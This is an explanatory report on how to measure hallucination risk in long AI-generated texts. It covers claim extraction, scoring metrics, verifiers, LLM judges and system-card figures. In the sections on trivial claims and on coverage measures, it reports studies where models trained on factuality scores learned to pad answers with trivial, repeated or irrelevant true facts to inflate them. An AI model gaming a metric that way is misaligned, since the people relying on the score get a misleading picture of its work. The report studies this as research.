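# Estimating the risk of hallucination in long AI-generated documents

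## What document-level risk means and which quantity to estimate

Estimating document-level hallucination risk means putting a number on how unreliable a long AI-generated text is as a whole, before anyone has checked all of it. Hallucinations are unfounded statements produced by a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They can be as fluent as sound statements, so readers can't identify them from the prose alone. In a short answer, a reader can often look up the one fact that matters, but a literature review or legal memo may contain hundreds of facts to check, most of them sound.

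That number depends on two choices that people often leave unstated: what the text has to agree with, and what the number counts.

### Claims, evidence and support

A claim is a short statement from the document that someone can check on its own. The sentence "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911" contains two claims. Evidence is the text the checker compares a claim against, either a source the user supplied or passages found by searching a collection or the web. Evidence supports a claim if a careful reader who had only that evidence would accept the claim. From here on, a hallucination is a statement in generated text that the chosen evidence does not support, whether the evidence contradicts it or never mentions it.

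Definitions of hallucination differ mainly in what the text has to agree with. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts output that is inconsistent with the user's input or with existing knowledge. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a University of Hong Kong evaluation of 37 Chinese and American models, separates "factual" hallucinations, which contradict reality, from "faithful" ones, which depart from the context the model received.

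Factual errors and unsupported claims can occur separately. Suppose a model summarises a hospital leaflet on paracetamol and adds that Americans call the drug acetaminophen, which the leaflet never mentions. The addition is true but unsupported. Now suppose the leaflet misprints the maximum daily dose for an adult as 40 grams instead of 4. A summary that repeats this figure is fully supported by the leaflet, but the dose could kill someone. A checker that compares the summary with the leaflet will flag the added name but miss the wrong dose.

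Retrieved evidence adds another complication, because the search may miss the passage that would have settled whether a claim is supported. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark discussed below, criticises a widely used checker called SAFE for this. SAFE reads only the snippets that a search engine returns, so it can mark a true claim as unsupported when the proof sits in a table deep inside the page. *HalluHard*'s own checker opens the full source that the model cited. It counts a hallucination if the reference is wrong or does not back the content, so a true statement with an invented citation fails. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper's rule is that the answers should not change over time.

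None of these standards is wrong. But a risk figure means little until its author names the evidence behind it.

### Four quantities with one name

Take a document with $n$ claims and let $K$ be the number of them that the evidence does not support. For a finished document $K$ is a fixed number that nobody knows yet, so the probabilities below describe the estimator's uncertainty about it. "Document risk" can then mean any of these:

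- The unsupported fraction, $K/n$, is the share of the document's claims that lack support.
- The any-error probability, $P(K \geq 1)$, is the probability that the document contains at least one unsupported claim.
- The expected number of unsupported claims is $E[K]$.
- The severity-weighted loss is $E[\sum_i w_i e_i]$, where $e_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ lacks support and 0 if it has it, and $w_i$ is the cost of getting that claim wrong.

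These quantities can rank two documents differently. Suppose a memo has 20 claims and one error, a wrong drug dose, while a report has 200 claims and four errors, all wrong page numbers. Someone has checked both in full, so the errors are known with certainty. Suppose also that a wrong dose counts as 10 units of harm and a wrong page number as 1.

| Quantity | Memo | Report | Decision it serves |
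|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported fraction | 5% | 2% | Ranking models |
| At least one unsupported claim | Yes | Yes | Releasing a document unread |
| Number of unsupported claims | 1 | 4 | Planning review time |
| Severity-weighted loss | 10 | 4 | High-stakes use |

The unsupported fraction works well for ranking models because it does not penalize a model merely for writing more. A known weakness is that a model can improve its score by making fewer and blander claims. Fan and colleagues try to limit this by sampling five claims from every response. That stops long responses from dominating the average, but a model that makes only safe, general claims would still score well.

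Someone who wants to publish a document without reading it cares about the any-error probability, which rises quickly with length. If 1% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, about 10% of ten-claim documents would contain an error, as would 63% of hundred-claim documents and 95% of three-hundred-claim documents. (Real errors are not independent. Fan and colleagues found that 3 to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer came back in its later ones.) For long documents, the probability is therefore nearly always close to 1 and hardly distinguishes a good document from a bad one. It becomes useful again if the publisher counts only serious errors or applies it to one section at a time.

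For planning review time, the natural quantity is the expected number of hallucinated claims, reported with the total number of claims, $n$, because an editor must check every claim and repair the hallucinated ones. Checking is the slower step. Two postgraduates took around ten hours to extract and label a little over 120 claims for Fan and colleagues, because they first had to understand the cited papers.

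High-stakes use calls for the weighted loss, which requires someone to choose the weights. That choice can change how documents rank. If a wrong page number had a weight of 3 instead of 1, the report in the table would score 12 and become the worse document.

### Two measures in the GPT-5 system card

The choice of quantity also matters for real systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety testing, reports factual errors in several models' responses to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another language model, with web access, looked for the errors. The card gives both the share of claims with a minor or major error and the share of responses with at least one major error. The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's chart. The last column uses them to estimate the average number of wrong claims per response. If a share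 $p$ of all claims is wrong and the average response has $c$ correct claims, it has about $cp/(1-p)$ wrong ones, assuming OpenAI pooled the claims of all responses.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
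| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

o3 has a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o but a higher share of responses with a major error. This may be partly because o3 made about one more claim per response, which gave it more chances to make a major error. Differences in severity may also contribute, because the response measure ignores minor errors. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the difference between the fraction of claims that are wrong and the chance that a response contains any error.

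We can't conclude much about how o3 and GPT-4o compare, because the gaps between them are 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points and the grading model agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims. The size of GPT-5's improvements is more reliable. OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking's rate of incorrect claims was 65% lower than o3's, and its rate of responses with a major error was 78% lower. For gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%. GPT-5's improvement therefore looks larger when measured by responses with a major error than by incorrect claims.

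The opposite happened with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI tested it on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and found that its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. The wide gap between the two figures makes this a better example than o3 and GPT-4o. The upgrade would make a real difference to a team that checks each claim before using it, but almost none to one that sends out answers unread.

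### Current rates

The August 2025 figures are out of date, and newer ones are hard to compare. OpenAI again used both measures on production-like prompts in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its December card for GPT-5.2. According to AIGazine, a news site, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of responses. In *Introducing GPT-5.2*, OpenAI explains that its claim-level error rates are much lower than its response-level rates because most responses contain many claims.

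AIGazine also gives the December results for GPT-5 Thinking, which were 1.1% and 7.3%. A model with the same name had scored 4.5% and 4.8% four months earlier, so the first rate fell while the second rose. Most likely OpenAI changed the prompts, the grader or the way it extracts claims. Whatever the reason, figures from successive cards don't form a reliable trend.

Later cards drop the claim-level rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) again uses conversations that users had flagged, and measures whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol on the same two measures. It also warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination,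 so the absolute rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", but the 4.2% is almost no use for estimating how many claims in a long document will be wrong. The post gives no unit, so the figure could be a share of claims or of responses. The benchmark may not test facts about the world at all. It appears in the post's table of alignment tests, and Astra's rate is about a third of Sol's, which matches OpenAI's statement elsewhere in the post that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the post to show that OpenAI cut Astra's figure to 2% within hours of the launch and then restored it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers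 at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items.

Benchmarks from outside the companies at least define their terms. HalluHard has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Each starts a conversation of three turns, in which another model plays the user and asks the follow-up questions, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. These are some of the hallucination rates that Fan and colleagues measured:

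| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |

The headline rate of 30.2% is for Opus 4.5 with web search, the best of the 17 configurations tested. It is the simple average of four domain rates that do not all measure the same thing. In the first three domains, the rate is the share of claims that are unsupported. In coding, it is the share of responses with at least one invented package or function, because a function call is hard to check outside its program. The average may be adequate for ranking models, but it does not predict anything about a particular document. The models also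 date from around the turn of 2026, and their makers have since replaced them.

Even so, HalluHard is a useful corrective to the very low rates from easier tests. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking without browsing on LongFact and FActScore, two older collections of prompts that ask for long factual answers and biographies, and found between 1.1% and 3.7% of claims wrong. On HalluHard's research questions, also without web search, Fan and colleagues measured a rate of 87.3% for the same model. Both numbers are shares of claims, but the questions and the standards of evidence differ. Half of HalluHard's research questions draw on papers with no more than 30 citations. OpenAI's grader could accept a claim based on anything it found on the web, while HalluHard also requires that the model's own citation exist and support the claim. Web search helps with the citations more than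 with the content. It cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references on research questions from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of the model's claims still went beyond what the cited source contained.

All these figures also come from short responses. OpenAI's had roughly six to nine claims each, and the ten that Fan and colleagues gave to human annotators had about twelve. A response-level rate measured on responses that short will be far too low for a report with 300 claims. A claim-level rate in principle applies better to long documents, but published values for a single model range from about 1% to nearly 90%, so it is a poor substitute for examining the document itself.

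There are two main ways to estimate the risk for a particular document. The first splits the text into claims and gives each a support score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the evidence backs it. A formula called an aggregation rule then combines those scores into one score for the document. Calibration turns raw support scores into support probabilities by adjusting them until, for example, the evidence supports about 90% of the claims scored 0.9. The second way uses a binary detector, which labels the document or each part of it only "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated". This is simpler and often cheaper, but a single flag on a whole document indicates only whether it contains an error, not how many there are or how much they matter.

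## Splitting the document into claims that can be checked

A document's accuracy score depends on how we split it into claims. Most factual sentences make several claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some of the facts but not others. A sentence with four true claims and one false one is 80% right if we score each claim, but counts as wrong if we score the sentence as a whole.

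### One passage, step by step

Most systems follow some version of the five steps below. The example passage has one error. Marie Curie and her husband shared their prize with Henri Becquerel, not Ernest Rutherford.

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband Pierre and Ernest Rutherford. Eight years later the Warsaw-born scientist won the prize in chemistry, the most inspiring achievement in the history of science.

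1. Cut the text into sentences. Here there are two.
2. Extract the claims. A language model finds five in the first sentence: Curie was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, Pierre was her husband, she shared the 1903 physics prize with Pierre, and she shared it with Rutherford. It finds three in the second: the scientist was born in Warsaw, the scientist won the prize in chemistry eight years later, and this was the most inspiring achievement in the history of science.
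3. Restore missing context. "The scientist won the prize in chemistry eight years later" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911". The name, the prize and the date all depend on the first sentence, so a model that sees only the second can't do this.
4. Drop what nobody can verify, which here is the remark about inspiration.
5. Remove duplicates. Curie's birthplace appears twice.

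Six claims remain. Evidence that gets these facts right supports five of them, so the passage scores 83%. Small changes to the procedure move that figure a long way:

| Split | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| No step 3, so both claims about "the scientist" fail | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| No step 4, so the opinion counts as unsupported | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| No step 5, so Warsaw counts twice | 6 of 7 | 86% |
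| Step 2 misses the Rutherford claim | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Whole sentences, ignoring the opinion | 1 of 2 | 50% |

The missed claim does the most harm, because nothing about a score of 100% invites a second look.

### From FActScore to VeriFact

FActScore breaks a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. For a response $y$ with atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

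$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a].$$

FActScore is the share of a text's atomic facts that a given source supports. Min and colleagues applied it to biographies, which consist mostly of specific, checkable statements, and used Wikipedia as the source. A model split the biographies into atomic facts, human annotators corrected them, and other annotators checked each one against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%.

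This formula gives every fact the same weight, a choice that *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) questions. The method also works poorly on other kinds of text. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, point out that it leaves pronouns in place, so a checker may have to verify a claim about "his" films without knowing whose they are. It also extracts every claim, even those no one could verify.

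SAFE, which checks claims against search results instead of Wikipedia, reuses FActScore's extraction prompt and adds two steps. One rewrites vague references, and the other discards claims that seem irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues found that the relevance step discards some good claims, while the extraction step still produces useless ones such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE split one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. If only the last claim is wrong, the remark still scores 75%.

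VeriScore replaces extraction, rewriting and filtering with a single step. The extractor works on one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after it as context, and lists only verifiable claims. Each claim should describe one event or state, together with the dates, places and other details that identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" is therefore kept as one claim, and a wrong year makes all of it unsupported. Opinions, advice and fiction should produce no claims. Song and colleagues extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 from stories.

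Three raters compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's only 26 times out of 360. This result is less decisive than it looks because the raters were asked to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. Song and colleagues also ran SAFE without its relevance step to save time and money.

In *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators reviewed 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to real users' prompts, looking for claims that read well but had lost information. They judged 12.7% of the claims incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For example, SAFE extracted the claim that the price of gold could drop by 20 to 50% or more, but left out the condition in the original answer that demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE also missed an average of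 1.24 claims per response, compared with 24.5 that it extracted. The missing claims were links between facts, such as one event causing another. This matters for analytical writing because the causes in a history report can be invented even if every date is right, and a check of the extracted claims will not catch this if the causal links are missing.

VeriFact adds a repair step to SAFE's extraction. Three language models check for incomplete and missing claims, and if any of them flags a problem, VeriFact rewrites the incomplete claim or adds the missing one. Individually, the models agreed poorly with the annotators, but together they caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing ones. False alarms do little damage because rewriting a sound claim usually leaves it sound. The repair step cut missing claims by 37%, and VeriFact produced 19.2% fewer incomplete claims than the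 best rival method.

### How far extraction errors move the score

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran several splitters on the same biographies and found that the FActScores varied with the splitter. They also counted the extracted claims that the original sentences actually made, and the average per biography ranged from 20.0 for one splitter to 42.3 for another.

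Scores based on different splitters are not comparable, and the problem is worse for counts than for percentages. If one splitter produces twice as many claims as another from the same document, roughly twice as many will be unsupported. A count of four unsupported claims is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how finely the splitter divided the text.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Two of the researchers read 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one misstated the original text, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without it. The gap between this and VeriFact's 12.7% probably has as much to do with what each study checked for as with the extractor. For example, a claim that the price of gold could drop by half makes sense on its own, but it isn't the claim in the answer.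 Anyone auditing an extractor should therefore compare its claims with the original sentences as well as check that they make sense.

### Trivial and repeated claims

Scoring a document by the share of its claims that are supported rewards any true claim, however uninformative. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to exploit this. Some versions learned to write biographies full of trivial facts, and others learned to repeat easy facts.

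| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore after CORE's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

By FActScore alone, GPT-2 writing next to nothing of substance beats a normal Mistral by 28 points.

CORE filters the claims before anyone checks them. One model tests whether any claim follows from another. A second model estimates how informative each claim $c_i$ is, with a weight of roughly $w_i=-\log P(c_i \mid H)$, where $H$ is a list of things true of almost any subject, such as "this is a person". The filter then chooses the claims to keep, setting $x_i=1$ for those and $x_i=0$ for the rest, so as to

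$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{with } x_i+x_j\leq 1 \text{ whenever } c_i \text{ entails } c_j \text{ or the reverse.}$$

If the claims include "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission" and "Michael Collins was a pilot", the method keeps only the first, which is more informative and implies the second. It also limits how many claims it keeps that the original text does not make.

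Padding lowers the fraction of claims that are unsupported but doesn't change the number of errors or the probability of at least one error. When removing duplicates, the system should merge repeated claims for scoring but record where each copy appears, because an editor has to correct a repeated error everywhere it occurs.

### Why longer answers score lower

Length affects accuracy even when nobody is gaming the score. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o about 183 people and 140 other subjects, and changed only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. For biographies, the share of claims that were supported fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The unsupported share in the biographies rose from 5.5% to 9.5%, an increase of almost three quarters.

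Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of biographies, and suggested that early mistakes might lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by putting false details in the first sentence and having GPT-4o continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as it was without the false details (91.2% against 90.8%). The amount of preceding text also made little difference. A 200-word section on a person's career scored 92.5% after about 100 words on their early life and 92.3% after about 400.

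The amount GPT-4o had to write on one topic did matter. It scored 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when it wrote 200 words on each of two topics than when it wrote 400 words on one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it recalls reliably and then uses ones it recalls less reliably.

Some of the decline may come from errors in the checking, since the automatic checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims and evidence for obscure details is harder to find. The experiment also covers only one model, now an old one, and stops at 500 words. A 5,000-word report covering many topics might be more accurate than the trend suggests, while one about a single obscure subject might be less accurate.

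### Measures that reward coverage

To stop short, safe answers from winning, SAFE introduced a measure called F1 at K, which VeriScore adopted. It combines the supported share with a form of recall, meaning how much of what the answer ought to contain is there. Let $n$ be the number of claims, $S$ the number of supported ones and $k$ a target number of supported claims (in lower case because $K$ already stands for the number of unsupported claims). Then

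$$P=\frac{S}{n},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{k},1\right),\qquad F_1@k=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and the score is 0 if $S$ is 0. Song and colleagues set $k$ to the median number of claims that responses contain in each domain. With a target of 20, three answers might compare like this:

| Answer | $P$ | $R$ | $F_1@k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 claims, all supported | 100% | 25% | 40% |
| 25 claims, 20 supported | 80% | 100% | 89% |
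| The same 25 plus 15 trivial truths | 88% | 100% | 93% |

The measure stops the very short answer from scoring highest, but the padded one still does. The score also depends on how recall is defined. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines it as $\min(n/k,1)$, where $n$ includes unsupported claims, so an answer with 25 claims, only five of them supported, gets full recall.

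In the VeriFact paper, Liu and colleagues object that a fixed target is too high for simple questions and too low for complex ones. Their benchmark, FactRBench, instead measures how many facts from a reference list an answer includes. They built the lists from well-rated Reddit answers or from verified claims in four models' answers, but no such list exists for a new report on a new subject.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call the target "semi-arbitrary" and instead report both the number and the share of supported claims. Their training experiments at Meta also show why neither number is enough. When they rewarded a small Llama model for its supported share alone, the share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but another language model preferred the new answers to the original Llama's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of supported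 claims raised the share to 74.5% but cut the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model added true but less relevant statements. In an early run, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes wrote one line about him, followed by many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding the supported share together with the other model's preference gave a share of 68.1% and a preference rate of 54.4%.

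These measures are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate the risk in a finished document, since a short memo gets a poor F1 at K even when it is accurate. To estimate that risk, it is enough to follow the advice of Min and colleagues and report the share of claims that are supported, along with the total number of claims.

### The case for leaving sentences whole

Splitting a response into claims and checking them is slow and expensive. Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriScore turns a typical 14-sentence response into 23 claims and needs about 60 model calls and searches, which take around 100 seconds. When Zhao and colleagues ran SAFE without parallel processing, it took 28.7 minutes and cost $0.49 per response.

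Much of the delay comes from running steps one at a time. Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore's time from two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, though they needed 32 high-end graphics processors to run the models. VeriFastScore instead searches the web with whole sentences, then has one small fine-tuned model extract and judge all the claims in a single pass, which makes it 6.6 times faster than VeriScore. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.94 when ranking models but at 0.80 for individual responses, and it misses 15% of VeriScore's claims and labels another 18% differently. It is therefore better suited to comparing models than to judging one document.

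The more serious objection is that splitting loses context, and this objection is older than FActScore. Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, checked news summaries with models trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Splitting the summaries into sentences raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on sound summaries and the accuracy on faulty ones, from 72.3% to 76.4%. Splitting the sentences into smaller parts, in a slightly different set-up, lowered it from 76.1% to 73.3%.

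*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences whole unless they look complicated. It draws a graph of each sentence, with a dot for each person, thing or date mentioned and a line between two dots if the sentence states a checkable connection between them. If the graph is in one piece and no two dots are more than three steps apart, the system checks the sentence as it stands. Otherwise it checks each connection, rewrites the unclear parts as fuller claims and searches again for those claims.

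With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, ElementCheck needed 26 model calls per response, compared with 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE. On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck and VeriScore both covered, ElementCheck was better at distinguishing supported, refuted and undecided sentences (57.1% balanced accuracy against 51.8%). When the systems only had to judge whether the evidence supported a sentence, they scored about the same (73.8% and 74.4%). The test scored whole sentences, so VeriScore's claims had to be matched back to them, which probably favoured ElementCheck.

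The graph seems to matter less than the second search. In a test where every system sent the same share of sentences for closer checking, choosing them with the graph rule scored 66.1%, while choosing them by length, by number of entities or at random scored 65.1% to 65.7%. In a separate test without the graph rule, searching again for the unclear parts raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%.

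A single verdict on a whole sentence also doesn't show how much of it is wrong. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) designed *TriQua* to keep both the context and the detail. In their example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments," TriQua stores the population as a core fact and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The checker receives all three together but scores them separately, so a wrong year lowers the score by a third instead of reducing it to zero. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, with the largest Qwen model they tested, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. This gain is small, and the human scores in the test were also based on small units.

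The best size for a claim probably depends on the text and on the model that checks it. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes one experiment in which the best size varied with the checker, and another in which training the splitter to suit the checker improved a standard accuracy measure by up to 6.24 points. *MedSNIP* (2026), a medical benchmark, sets the size by hand. A consumer-health sentence listing three side effects becomes three claims, while a sentence in a clinical case normally stays whole to keep chains of causes intact.

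How finely to split the document also depends on the quantity being estimated. Whole sentences are small enough for estimating the probability that the document contains any error, because one false claim makes both its sentence and the document wrong. Estimating the fraction of the content that is unsupported requires smaller units, because otherwise a report with one error in every sentence would get the same score as a report in which every claim is false.

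## Scoring each claim against evidence

A checker computes an extracted claim's support score by finding passages that might confirm or refute the claim, scoring how well each one supports it, and keeping the highest score.

The example here is the false claim from the Curie passage: "Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Ernest Rutherford." Its scores below are made up to show the arithmetic.

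### Finding passages and keeping the best one

If the source is short, the checker can skip the search and compare the claim with every sentence. For a large collection or the web, the claim becomes a search query. The search tool ranks passages by shared words or similar meaning, and the checker keeps the top few. Suppose it returns these:

- A: "The 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics went half to Henri Becquerel and half jointly to Pierre and Marie Curie."
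- B: "Ernest Rutherford won the 1908 Nobel Prize in Chemistry."
- C: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867."

Passage A shows whether the claim is true because it lists all the winners. If the search had found only B and C, even a perfect judge could only have reported that nothing supported the claim.

With $P$ for the set of passages and $J(p,c)$ for the judge's score of claim $c$ against passage $p$, the support score is

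$$s(c)=\max_{p\in P} J(p,c).$$

The maximum makes more sense than the average because one good passage is enough to support a claim, and most passages in a long source are about something else. But every extra passage gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a source has 664 sentences, and the judge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly finding support for a claim in each one. If these errors are independent, an unsupported claim will pass nearly half the time.

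### Entailment models

An entailment model is a fairly small language model that takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second. It returns three probabilities that add up to 1: $p_{ent}$ that the passage entails the claim, $p_{con}$ that it contradicts the claim, and $p_{neu}$ that it does neither. The simplest support score is $p_{ent}$. Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, instead use $p_{ent}-p_{con}$, and keep the source sentence with the highest result. For the Rutherford claim, this might give:

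| Passage | $p_{ent}$ | $p_{neu}$ | $p_{con}$ | $p_{ent}-p_{con}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the 1903 winners) | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.85 | −0.82 |
| B (Rutherford's prize) | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| C (Curie's birthplace) | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The highest value is 0.00, from the sentence about Curie's birthplace, so the contradiction in passage A doesn't affect the result. Scirè and colleagues subtract $p_{con}$ to penalise claims that conflict with anything in the source, but taking the maximum mostly undoes this, since nearly every source has some irrelevant sentence that scores about 0. Contradicted claims and absent claims therefore both score near 0. This is fine if both count as hallucinations, but recording the highest $p_{con}$ separately helps when the goal is to find contradictions. The true claim that Curie shared the prize with Pierre might score 0.95 against passage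 A.

FENICE takes two more steps when checking a claim against single sentences isn't enough. First, it replaces descriptions in the highest-scoring sentence with the names they refer to. In one example, a claim about the rugby player Billy Vunipola scored only 0.6 because the source sentence called him "the 24-years-old player". If the score is still below 0.8, FENICE checks the claim against every run of five consecutive sentences and then the whole document.

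Adding longer source passages improved accuracy the most. On recent news summaries, Scirè and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 55.9% by comparing summary sentences with source sentences. Splitting the summaries into claims raised it to 58.8%, restoring names raised it to 61.5%, and adding longer passages raised it to 71.6%. On summaries of stories that averaged 664 sentences, their method, FENICE, reached 66.2%, which was better than its rivals but not good.

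### Small trained verifiers

Entailment models usually learn from pairs of short texts, so they are poorly prepared to check a claim against a full page. Small verifiers are trained more directly for that task. AlignScore learned from several verification tasks, including entailment, and compares a text with large blocks of the source. MiniCheck learned from synthetic examples designed to be hard. To teach it to check every part of a claim, the training data includes claims that take several sentences to support, paired with passages where one sentence has been deleted so that only part of the claim is supported.

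Both return a single number. MiniCheck might give the Rutherford claim 0.04 against passage A and 0.02 against passage C, so the support score is 0.04. The number doesn't show whether the evidence contradicts the claim or never mentions it.

Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained HalluGuard, a model with 4 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning and then give a label and a justification. One source text reports that Apple shares hit record highs after strong international sales, briefly valuing the company at $900 billion. A claim that repeats this is supported. A claim that the shares fell sharply contradicts the text, and a claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets drove the rise adds information that isn't in it. HalluGuard labels both of these claims "hallucinated".

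To make the training data, Bergeron and colleagues had a large model rewrite about 86,000 web documents in different styles and write one claim for each. Half of the claims were supported by their documents. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model then judged every claim. After filtering out cases where the 32-billion-parameter model was probably wrong, they trained HalluGuard to prefer its answers over the smaller model's.

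Written reasoning makes these small models much more accurate. Without it, HalluGuard's balanced accuracy on a shared benchmark fell from 75.7% to 67.6%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports an even larger effect for a 1-billion-parameter model, which scored 78.1% with reasoning and 57.5% without. The model needs training to benefit, since prompting the untrained version to reason lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%. The trained model scored only 64.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

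For the Rutherford claim, HalluGuard would return "hallucinated" and might mention Becquerel in its justification. This is more useful to an editor than a score of 0.04, but it isn't a support score. Getting a number from a model that writes labels requires one of the methods below.

### Large models as judges

A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra can act as a judge without special training. The prompt contains the claim, the passages and a rule for deciding. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) instructed the judge to use only the evidence and to reject a claim if any important part of it was missing from the evidence, contradicted or exaggerated.

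One way to get a score is from label probabilities. Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gives 0.03 to "supported" and 0.95 to "unsupported" for the Rutherford claim, the score is

$$\frac{0.03}{0.03+0.95}\approx 0.03.$$

Using the label's probability as the score works less well when the model reasons first. The reasoning usually determines the label before the model writes it, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 even if a second run would have produced the opposite label.

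The alternative is to run the judge several times and use the fraction of runs that return "supported" as the score. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one and can't distinguish a claim that should score 0.97 from one that should score 1. But there is little choice for some models, because their providers don't reveal token probabilities. OpenAI's interface, for example, rejected Do Rosario and Atef's request for GPT-6 Astra's. They could have asked Astra to write out its confidence as a number, but they consider that a different quantity from a probability and refused to compare the two.

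During 2026 several companies released "decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 claims to one of these, Jev, and to Astra:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims approved | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 74.1% | 13.1% | $10.70 |

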